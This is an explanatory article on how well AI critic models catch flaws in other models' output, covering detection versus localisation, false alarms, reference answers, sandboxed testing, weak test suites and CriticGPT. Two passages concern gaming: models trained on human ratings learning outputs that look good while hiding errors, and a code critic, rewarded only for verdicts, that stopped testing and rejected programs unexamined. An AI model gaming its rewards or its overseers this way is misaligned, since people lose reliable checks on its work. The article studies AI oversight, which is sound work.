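# Error locality and decomposability as predictors of whether critics catch flaws

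## What does it mean for a critic to catch a flaw, and what could predict it?

A critic is a language model that examines another model's output, such as a program, proof, summary or business report, and describes its flaws. A critic that returns only "accept" or "reject" is a verifier, and one that returns a score or a preference is a judge. Critics find some flaws easily and miss others, and which ones they find may depend as much on the task as on the strength of the model. Researchers would therefore like to predict from the task which flaws a critic will find.

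Developers rely on critics because models produce more than people can check, and some of it is difficult to check. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's automated code reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day by October 2025. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives finding every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay as examples of difficult tasks. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so if raters keep overlooking a certain kind of error, the model may learn to produce outputs that look good but contain it.

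Critics can help people find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid readers to look for flaws in summaries, some of which other people had written to mislead. Readers working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw a handful of machine-written critiques found it 45% of the time.

### Detecting, localising and correcting

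"Catching" a flaw can mean detecting that something is wrong, localising the error (saying where it is) or correcting it. A reviewer who writes "these costs look too high" has at best detected an error. *MedErrBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical text, scores the three as separate sub-tasks, which is useful because a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors separately from correcting them. They took 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and recorded the first wrong step, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, correctly identified that step, or the absence of one, 52.87% of the time. They then gave PaLM 2 the locations of its mistakes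 and had it redo each solution from that point. It corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. When they gave it a random location instead, the range was 5% to 22%.

Those models are long out of date. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still calls localisation the binding constraint, but cites Tyen and colleagues for this and offers no new measurement. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) provide newer measurements in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to hard physics questions and asked eight critics, some weak and some very strong, to find the first false step without seeing the correct answer. On average, the critics flagged 61.9% of the flawed solutions but named the exact step in only 26.1%.

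Some of that shortfall comes from ambiguous labels. Physicists and a separate panel of AI models had also marked the solutions, and when both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. On the 19 solutions where all the labels agreed, the critics' rate of exact localisation rose to 38.2%, which still left a large gap between detecting and localising flaws.

The reverse failure also occurs, in which a critic looks in the right place but cannot tell whether anything is wrong there. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) used clinical notes with planted errors, which experimenters insert on purpose, whereas Yeadon and colleagues studied natural errors, which a model or person makes unprompted. Each flawed note had a clean twin that differed by one sentence, and the models had to quote their evidence before giving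 a verdict. Many models declared both twins wrong. In those failed pairs, on one English test set, they had quoted the erroneous sentence in the flawed note 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% expected from a random pick.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A critic's detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. If 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, a critic that flags all 100 catches the 20 flawed outputs but also wrongly flags the 80 sound ones. Both rates are 100%, and its flags carry no information. A critic that flags nothing is just as useless, because its detection rate is zero along with its false alarm rate.

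Now suppose that a critic flags 16 of the 20 flawed outputs and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its detection rate is 80%, its false alarm rate is 10%, and two out of three flags are genuine. Its usefulness also depends on how common flaws are. If a better writer produces only 20 flawed outputs in 1,000, the same critic raises 16 genuine flags and 98 false ones, so a person who checks every flag finds no flaw about six times out of seven. A critic can also raise a false alarm about a sound part of a flawed output, for example by objecting to a correct paragraph and missing the wrong one beside it.

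Some critics flag nearly everything. In the physics study, DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of the flawed solutions and 92.2% of the sound ones, while Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 72.6% and 3.9%, respectively. The DeepSeek model would rank first by detection rate alone. Zhang and Beheshti found the same pattern among smaller models: Google's Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of flawed notes and 92.8% of clean ones. Random guessing would judge both notes in a flawed-clean pair correctly 25% of the time, and 13 of their 15 models did worse. All 15 had downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which they ran on one test set for comparison, got both right in 42.3% of pairs.

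F1, a popular summary score, hides indiscriminate flagging. It combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and doesn't count sound outputs that the critic correctly clears. When half the outputs are flawed, a critic that flags everything gets a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the critic's purpose. Trębacz and colleagues wanted their reviewer to comment only when the expected harm prevented outweighs the effort of a person checking the comment plus the expected harm of a false alarm. They accepted a lower detection rate to meet this standard, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. For the automated checks that developers use while training a model, they recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more bugs, because a missed bug does more harm there than a false alarm.

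### A good critic and a verification advantage

A "gap" between checking and producing can mean either a high detection rate or a verification advantage. A model has a verification advantage to the extent that checking an output is easier, takes fewer resources or is more accurate than producing a correct one.

A model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 99 times in 100, and spots wrong sums equally well, has an excellent detection rate but almost no verification advantage. The textbook chapter *8.1 Oversight* uses Sudoku, the usual example of a task that is easier to check than to solve. Filling the grid takes trial and error, while checking a full grid means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. A model could fail at most puzzles and still check every solution perfectly. The same chapter points out that confirming a program is secure can be harder than writing it, since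 the checker has to rule out every hole an attacker could use, and one is enough. The distinction between detection rate and verification advantage matters because developers most want critics for work at the edge of what models can do, and a high detection rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a critic will perform there.

Measuring the advantage is awkward. A coin toss gets half of all accept-or-reject decisions right but will almost never produce the sum of two six-digit numbers, so the raw percentages are not comparable. Saunders and colleagues got round this by measuring everything through the quality of the answers that result. They fine-tuned models of five sizes to write answers, to judge whether an answer contains a flaw, and to write critiques, and then compared:

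- **Generation (G):** the model writes one answer, and the researchers record its average quality.
- **Discrimination (D):** the model writes two answers, and they keep the one that it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique (C):** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. An outside checker decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and they keep the answer that comes off better.

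Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and its two attempts fail independently. Both are wrong in 16% of cases, so a perfect selector would reach 84%, and one that picks at random would stay at 60%. The distance from G to D is the verification advantage, measured in accuracy. The distance from C to D shows how much better the model is at telling good answers from bad than at explaining the difference.

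The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, with people as the outside checkers. A hand-written program did the checking for four artificial tasks: adding six-digit numbers, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT), putting words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text (RACE). Discrimination (D) and critique (C) both consistently beat G, except where the models could not do the task at all. Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and 3-SAT, but worse on addition, RACE and, according to the paper's appendix, alphabetising. Its lead on summaries stayed about the same as models grew.

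The summary result may mean that the models detected flaws they could not, or did not, describe. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that the discriminator may simply recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor, without detecting any flaw.

Critique beats discrimination on the simpler tasks because an outside checker tests each critique. In the addition task, a critique names one digit and gives its correct value, and a program confirms or rejects it. The model can therefore offer a critique it barely believes, since the program will reject it if it is wrong, and a correct answer is not marked as flawed. The discriminator gets no such check, so C measures the model plus some help from its checker. Saunders and colleagues suspected that critique would fall behind discrimination if the model had to judge its own critiques on these tasks, but they did not test this.

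In all four artificial tasks, a valid critique points at one small thing: a digit, an unsatisfied clause, a misplaced word or a question with a wrong answer. Yet the result for 3-SAT was the opposite of the results for the other three, so being able to point at the flaw is evidently not the only thing that matters.

These were 2022 models that had learned only by imitating human examples. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer is a much later system that runs on the same underlying model as OpenAI's code writer, Codex. It commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. It also found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which is a verification advantage in computation. But the test included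 only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so missing a bug that nobody had spotted could not lower the reviewer's score.

### Four possible predictors, in one flawed report

Suppose a model writes a ten-page report on the cost of building a sports hall in Britain. A table on page 4 lists £120,000, £45,000 and £30,000 and gives the total as £205,000 instead of £195,000. Page 1 gives the roof area as 900 square metres, but the costing on page 9 uses 1,100. The report leaves out the cost of connecting the hall to the electricity grid. Page 6 gives the standard rate of value-added tax as 15%, when it is 20%.

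Four flaws in one document is realistic. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports 187 errors in 50 real financial documents, an average of nearly four per document. Its benchmark includes errors similar to the flaws above, such as wrong calculations, missing figures and a report that gives growth as 10.9% in its opening but 5.7% in a later table.

Which of these flaws a critic finds may depend on whether the critic has access to ground truth, an answer or test result known to be right independently of the critic's opinion. A spreadsheet can check the total on page 4, but no program can determine whether the report has left out a cost unless somebody already has a complete list to compare it with.

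Whether a critic catches a flaw may depend on how concentrated the error is. A reader can spot a wrong total by looking at one table. If a document gives two different roof areas, both plausible, the reader has to remember the first on reaching the second to notice the conflict.

A task is decomposable if its output is correct exactly when each of its parts passes a separate check. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues singled out this property as favourable for self-correction. The arithmetic in the report is decomposable because each sum can be checked alone. The report as a whole is not decomposable by page, since ten critics could each check one page perfectly and all miss the conflict over the roof. Giving a critic every pair of pages would expose the conflict, but that takes 45 readings.

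The last candidate is the knowledge needed to recognize the flaw. A critic can check the total with arithmetic alone. Checking the tax rate requires knowing the correct rate, which the writer got wrong, and a critic built on the same model may well make the same mistake. Similarly, only a reader who knows what a sports hall needs will notice the missing grid connection.

### Where the error is and where it shows

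The word "local" causes trouble in this literature, because an error has two kinds of location. The error site is the part of the output that the writer would have to change to remove the error. The smallest set of passages that a reader must compare to see that something is wrong has no settled name, and "evidence span" will serve. In the sports hall report the two come apart:

| Flaw | Error site | Evidence span |
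|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | The total on page 4 | The table on page 4 |
| Conflicting roof areas | Whichever figure is wrong | Page 1 and page 9 |
| Missing grid connection | The cost table, which needs another line | The whole report |
| False tax rate | One sentence on page 6 | That sentence, for a reader who knows the rate |

A local error has one site, and its evidence span is little more than that site. The wrong total and the false tax rate are both local errors, although a critic may find the tax rate much harder to catch. A dispersed error either has many sites or shows only when a reader compares distant parts. The conflicting roof areas are a dispersed error, even though changing one number fixes them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) left dispersed errors to future work.

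Studies often fix one of these locations and let the other vary. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for AI research agents, plants each flaw by editing a single step of the agent's work or a single stretch of its report. Every flaw is therefore local by site, but some are structural failures that a judge can recognise only by tracing the work across several stages. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) counts most contradictions in a long story as "window-local" if they surface within the story's closing portion. The label depends on where the contradiction appears, not on how far back a reader must go to find what it contradicts.

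*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) uses "local" in yet another sense, calling an argument locally sound if each step holds up when read alone. Of 313 arguments that failed to establish the submitted answer, 145 (46.3%) were locally sound, so a critic checking them step by step would have found nothing to object to. Most of those 145 pursued the wrong target or proved something other than the submitted answer.

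Other benchmarks increase both the number of sites an error occupies and the distance between the passages a critic must compare. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) tests models on academic papers with planted errors. Its instructions for planting them require more than two small edits on different pages or paragraphs for each error, and favor edits that force a reader to cross-check two places. If a critic misses such an error, we can't tell from the result alone whether the number of sites or the distance between the passages caused the miss.

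## How much does it help when the output can be run or compared with a known answer?

A critic that only reads an output has to judge whether it is right. Running the output or comparing it with a reference answer replaces much of that judgement with a comparison. For example, a critic can find the wrong total in the sports hall report by recalculating it in a spreadsheet, without knowing what a sports hall costs. The comparison misleads only if the reference answer or test is wrong or doesn't cover the flawed part of the output.

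Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a reference answer helps. They had a small model answer the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and asked other models to grade its answers. The researchers scored each grader's agreement with the true grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it saw only the question and the response, and 0.98 when it also saw the correct answer. A Qwen3 model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the correct answer, far above V3's score without it.

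A program produced the true grades by comparing responses with the same reference answers, so a mistake in a reference could not count against the graders that used it. But on two other benchmarks, which people graded, models with reference answers again agreed with the true grades much better than models without them. V3 dates from 2024, and newer critics do better without reference answers. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, Fable 5 caught most of the flawed solutions without seeing the correct answers, but it missed more than a quarter.

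Reference answers work best when there is essentially one right answer. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph (a network of points and lines) containing a loop. Checking the graph for a loop is easy, but deciding whether it is equivalent to a reference graph can be hard, and a different graph may be just as correct. Comparing a final answer with a reference also doesn't check the reasoning that led to it.

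### Making a task easier to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Others are harder to check. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in seconds that would take years to test.

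Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem that might be hard to mark from scratch. A good set of tests lets a computer quickly check whether a program works, which is tedious to do by reading the code. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a checker with a list of famous ones can confirm many answers, but still has to look up any name that isn't on the list. Writing the key or the tests may take as much knowledge as doing the task, but they only have to be written once and can then be used to check any number of attempts.

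Wei is mainly interested in training. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale:** a checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
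5. **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions by quality.

The speed and scale of checking mostly affect how much effort it takes. Whether a critic catches flaws depends more on having an objectively correct answer and a check with little noise. A test suite can be fast, easy to run and objective but still noisy, because a wrong program may pass every test.

### Checking a matrix product

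Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) shows how large a verification advantage can be and where it comes from. Each number in the product AB is the sum of the numbers in a row of A multiplied by the corresponding numbers in a column of B. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the school method takes about n^3 multiplications. Someone given a matrix C could check whether it equals AB by repeating all that work and comparing the results.

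The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way in the 1970s. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and multiplies B by r, which gives another list of n numbers. It multiplies A by that list to get A(Br), then multiplies C by r and compares Cr with A(Br). If C is correct, the two always match.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but someone has written 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

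| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

Half of the choices expose the error. They also show that it is in the second row, since that is where the results differ.

A wrong C of any size passes the check A(Br) = Cr at most half the time. It differs from AB by some nonzero d in at least one entry, say in row i and column j. If the other entries of r stay fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in row i by d, so the gap can't be zero in both cases. The possible lists r therefore fall into pairs, and at least one list in each pair exposes the error. A wrong C passes k independent trials with probability at most 2^-k, which is less than one in a million for 20 trials.

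Each trial multiplies a grid by a list three times, and each multiplication takes on the order of n^2 operations. For two grids with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take roughly one-seventeenth of the arithmetic of the school method. Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap, and nobody could rule out one almost as fast as the check until OpenAI published a proof in November 2026 that none exists. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof puts the exponent for multiplication at no less than 2.25, and that OpenAI's October result showed algorithms can get arbitrarily close to that. On these results, multiplying very large grids takes about n^2.25 operations, while checking takes about n^2. The computer-checked version of the November proof covers methods that never divide, according to a Russian news report,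 *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

A language model that reads A, B and C and gives its opinion gets none of this advantage, because the saving comes entirely from doing exact arithmetic on r, and to a reader a wrong 51 looks as plausible as the correct 50. The model has to run the check or write out every step without a mistake.

### Why checking is not easier in general

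The idea that checking is easier than producing draws heavily on the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that it includes problems no computer can solve quickly. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't follow that checking is easy in general.

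For some problems, producing an answer is easier than checking one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops. The producer can choose one simple example, while the checker has to handle any program it is given, possibly one written to fool it. It is similarly hard to confirm that a program works on all inputs, because a few successful trials aren't enough, although a single counterexample would refute the claim.

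Defenders of checking reply that the checker can reject work that is hard to check. If someone asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one they receive does, they can ask for one that obviously stops. They can also ask for supporting evidence. Checking whether 8,633 is the product of two primes is much easier if the producer supplies the factors, 89 and 97. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof that a program is correct, even when it could not have found the proof.

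The defenders also argue from everyday experience that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often expose a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. The sceptics answer that checking is easier in these cases only because nobody expects reviewers and investigators to catch everything, and that few people would feel able to review a paper if missing one error were a disaster. The defenders reply that few would feel able to write one in that case either, and that a decent chance of catching each flaw is often enough.

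They also argue that a critic can do the searching. It may be very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but if a critic names the hole and shows how to exploit it, anyone can try the attack. This is a good reason to trust a critic's flags when they come with evidence, but a much weaker reason to trust that a program is safe when the critic flags nothing. Developers could fix every hole a critic demonstrates and still not know whether any remain, and a hole that is hard to recognise even when pointed out would probably never come up as a counterexample.

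Tests of programs have the same limitation, because running a program shows flaws only on the inputs that somebody tries. Suppose a program calls a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by four. It would pass a test on every year from 1901 to 2099, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years.

### What critics gain from running code

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared critics that could run code with critics that could not. Each critic saw a programming-contest problem and one attempted solution, and had to say whether the program was correct. If the critic suspected a fault, it also had to supply an input that would break the program, and a separate system then ran the program on that input. Some critics answered in one go, while others could first write and run tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). None saw the contest's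 official tests.

The main test set contained 900 programs by people and models, two-thirds of them wrong. Two models took part both with and without a sandbox:

| Critic | Correct verdicts, easier problems | Correct verdicts, harder problems | Wrong programs broken, easier problems | Wrong programs broken, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, reading only | 66.4% | 64.6% | 32.0% | 21.7% |
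| Qwen3.6-35B, with sandbox | 85.6% | 65.3% | 79.4% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reading only | 74.9% | 68.7% | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with sandbox | 96.3% | 77.6% | 92.8% | 65.3% |

Both models broke many more wrong programs when they could run code in a sandbox, but their verdicts improved less evenly. A critic that rejected every program would be right 66.7% of the time, and on the harder problems Qwen did no better than that even with a sandbox. The critics with a sandbox also worked over several turns, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

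A second test set held only wrong programs, including 1,046 that had passed the standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. On this set, the sandbox lowered the detection rate from 87.6% to 67.4% for Qwen and from 73.1% to 63.2% for DeepSeek. But it raised the share of programs for which the critic found an input that broke them, from 10.9% to 31.5% for Qwen and from 22.0% to 49.4% for DeepSeek. Critics that only read the code had apparently rejected many programs without being able to show what was wrong. A critic that tries a few inputs in the sandbox and sees them all pass may wrongly conclude that the program is fine.

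A critic with a sandbox may still not use it well. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen further, and when they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, it nearly stopped running tests. Most of the training programs were wrong, so it could earn rewards by rejecting them without examining them. When they instead gave most of the reward for finding an input that actually broke the program, the resulting critic reached 84.5% correct verdicts on the harder contest problems and broke 79.4% of the wrong programs. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 87.6% of them just by reading the code, so a strong enough model can make up for not running it, at least on short contest programs.

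Weaker judges that only read code make both kinds of error, rejecting correct programs and accepting wrong ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models to judge short programs without running them, and found that they often rejected correct code. More elaborate instructions made this worse. The judge in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) was far too lenient. It read programs by two models whose further training had damaged their output, and accepted some that were not even valid code. With 128 attempts at each problem, it credited the two models with solving 95.2% and 96.4% of the problems, but running the programs showed that they had solved 30.2% and 28.3%. This way of scoring exaggerates small weaknesses in a judge, because a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts a single attempt. A judge that accepts only 2% of wrong programs, independently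 each time, would accept at least one of 128 wrong programs about 92% of the time.

### Reviewing changes to real software

Contest programs are short and self-contained. In real software, a change to one file may break another, so a critic that sees only the changed lines (the "diff") may lack the evidence it needs. Trębacz and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-5 read and run all of a project's code. Human assessors found that its reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff. Because GPT-5 could both read and run the code, it's unclear which helped more.

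More context helps only if it is relevant. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a code review benchmark, describes a case in which a search tool selected mostly irrelevant passages from the repository in advance. The reviewer was no better off than with the diff alone, and could reliably catch only problems visible in the diff, such as spelling mistakes and style violations. Critics that look up what they need during the review have an advantage, but they still miss many defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which supplies the repository with every task, the best of nine review systems found only about a third of the known defects.

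Several studies have compared verifiers that run code with verifiers that only read it. They use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source projects. A solver writes many patches (proposed code changes) for each issue, and a verifier picks one. The chosen patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes tests that the verifier never sees.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write tests and another to judge patches by reading them. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository and write either tests or a checklist. GPT-5 then used the checklist to mark patches without running them. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that only reads patches and compared it with earlier verifiers, including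 some that write and run tests. The percentages below are the share of issues resolved, and "perfect choice" means picking a patch that passes the hidden tests whenever there is one.

| Study and solver | Patches per issue | No verifier | Best with model-written tests | Best by reading only | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
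| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% | Not given |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% | Not given |

Running code ties with reading in the first row and does worse by 5 to 7 percentage points in the others. The "perfect choice" column also comes from running code, but with tests that people wrote for the issue. The verifiers lacked that ground truth, and tests made up by a model don't supply it. Shum and colleagues' reading-only verifier also benefited considerably from execution, because it learned from examples that they had labelled by running tests.

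Jain and colleagues found that many model-written tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others rejected even the correct patch. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best-ranked wrong patches from the correct ones. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

To write a test, a model has to predict the correct output, which can be as hard as solving the problem. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 3 to 72 billion parameters wrote test suites for short programming tasks. The suites caught 94% to 99.8% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones, although the same models could judge programs fairly well by reading them. This can happen because a single wrong test is enough to reject a correct program. A model that predicts each output correctly 90% of the time will get all the tests in a suite of ten right only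 about 35% of the time.

Jain and colleagues gave their reading-only verifier the solver's notes along with the patch. When they removed the notes, its result dropped from 42.8% to 37.6%. The verifier therefore relied partly on the solver's description of its own work, which is a weakness because that description can sound confident when the patch is wrong.

Because the two methods fail differently, combining them works better than using either alone. Jain and colleagues used the reading-only verifier to shortlist patches and then ranked the shortlist mainly by tests, which raised the share of resolved issues to 51.0%. More than half of that improvement came from tests that already existed in the projects. Shum and colleagues found that combining the methods also helps in training. A model that learned from both test results and the reading-only verifier resolved 54.8% of issues, compared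 with 51.8% for one that learned from test results alone.

### Flaws that survive the tests

Even tests written by people miss many errors. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench and found 36 issues whose original tests were too weak. Of the patches that had passed the original tests for those issues, 15.7% were wrong in the Verified set and 28.4% in the Lite set. These rates apply only to issues with weak tests, so the rate across the whole benchmark is lower.

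*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why tests pass wrong patches. Some tests never run the code that the patch changed, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. To find the second kind of gap, its method creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%.

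Some of those rejections may be mistaken. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that SWE-ABS's developers inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found that, for 53 of the 500 issues, some tests required details specific to the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests, but making tests stricter can still raise the false alarm rate along with the detection rate. An OpenAI audit of the benchmark also found tests that required a particular implementation or behavior not mentioned in the issue.

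A formal proof covers every input, so it avoids the problem of untried inputs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications, which state precisely what the corrected code must do, for all 500 issues. They used these to check patches by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed. When they gave the model a correct specification to work from, it resolved 95.1% of issues, up from 85.0%, but it did no better when it wrote its own specification.

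Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. One of the issues concerns a chart that cuts off part of the data, and the fix has to compute the smallest box that contains every point. If the specification required only that no point lie outside the box, an enormous box would satisfy it. The full specification also requires each side of the box to touch at least one point. A computer can't prove that a specification captures what people wanted, even when it can prove that the code meets it.

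Tests can miss the same kind of error. If a program wrongly charges value-added tax at 15%, tests written by someone who also thought the rate was 15% won't catch the mistake. A patch can also pass by removing the reported symptom without fixing its cause. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored poorly on their checklists. GPT-5 classified 54% of the checklist's objections as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classified the rest as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise misplaced. GPT-5 had also scored the patches against the checklists, so people still need to confirm the 54% figure.

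Poor design, such as duplicated code, confusing names or needlessly wide edits, can leave a program's output unchanged on every input. No test of the output can then reveal the flaw, so a critic has to find it by reading the code.

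## Are errors confined to one step easier to catch?

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find flaws in code by reading it. CriticGPT reviews short programs written by ChatGPT, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

Most of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs. Paid programmers edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then described it as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked the programmers to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. In one example, a function should return several separate empty lists, but a bug confined to one short expression makes it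 return the same list several times, so an item added to one appears in all of them.

A CriticGPT critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. To get more thorough critiques, the researchers repeatedly forced the model to begin another quotation and used a learned score to choose among the results. Both the training data and the format depend on errors being local, because programmers who plant bugs know exactly where they are, and each comment must be attached to a quoted passage.

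CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred its critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. Somebody had already spotted and described the natural bugs too, and they were less severe and easier for people to catch, so the difference between those rates doesn't show that local errors are easier. OpenAI acknowledged that the work covered errors "that can be pointed out in one place", so it doesn't compare them with errors that can't. OpenAI's later code reviewer can read and run a whole project, which at least gives it access to evidence outside the passage it comments on.

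### Why one place should be easier

A critic checking the total in the sports hall report has little to read and only needs to answer whether the three figures add up to £205,000. A critic asked whether the whole report is sound must first work out what to check.

Other people can also confirm a local finding quickly. CriticGPT's raters agreed more often on whether a critique had caught a particular bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained without the planted bugs were much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspected that disagreement among raters was the reason. But raters judging planted bugs had a written description of the bug, so this evidence supports the value of knowing what the error is as much as the value of its being in one place.

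### What length does to a local error

A local error may be easy to see and still hard to report reliably, because a long output gives a critic many chances to object to something sound. Suppose an output has n steps and at most one of them is flawed. The critic checks each step separately and flags the output if it objects to any step. It objects to a flawed step with probability d and to a sound step with probability f. The chances of flagging the output are then:

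- **Flawed output:** 1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)^(n − 1)
- **Sound output:** 1 − (1 − f)^n

With d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the critic looks accurate on any single step. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any step, the chance that the first step the critic objects to is the flawed one is d(1 − (1 − f)^n) / (nf), shown in the last column below.

| Steps | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | First objection is to the flawed step |
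|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 10% | 77% |
| 20 | 86% | 33% | 66% |
| 50 | 93% | 64% | 51% |

The detection rate rises with length only because a false alarm about a sound step counts as catching the flawed output. As length increases, the critic gets worse at locating the flaw, and its flags become less informative. To keep the false alarm rate for a 50-step output at 10%, the critic would need to flag only about 0.2% of sound steps, a tenth as many as before. A critic that cautious would probably miss more real errors.

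The formulas assume that mistakes about different steps are independent. But a critic that misunderstands some notation may object to every step that uses it, or to none. When false alarms cluster like this, fewer sound outputs receive at least one. If the critic objected either to every step of a sound output or to none, the false alarm rate would stay at 2% however long the output was. The formulas also assume that d and f don't change with length, and that a flawed step doesn't affect how the critic sees the steps after it.

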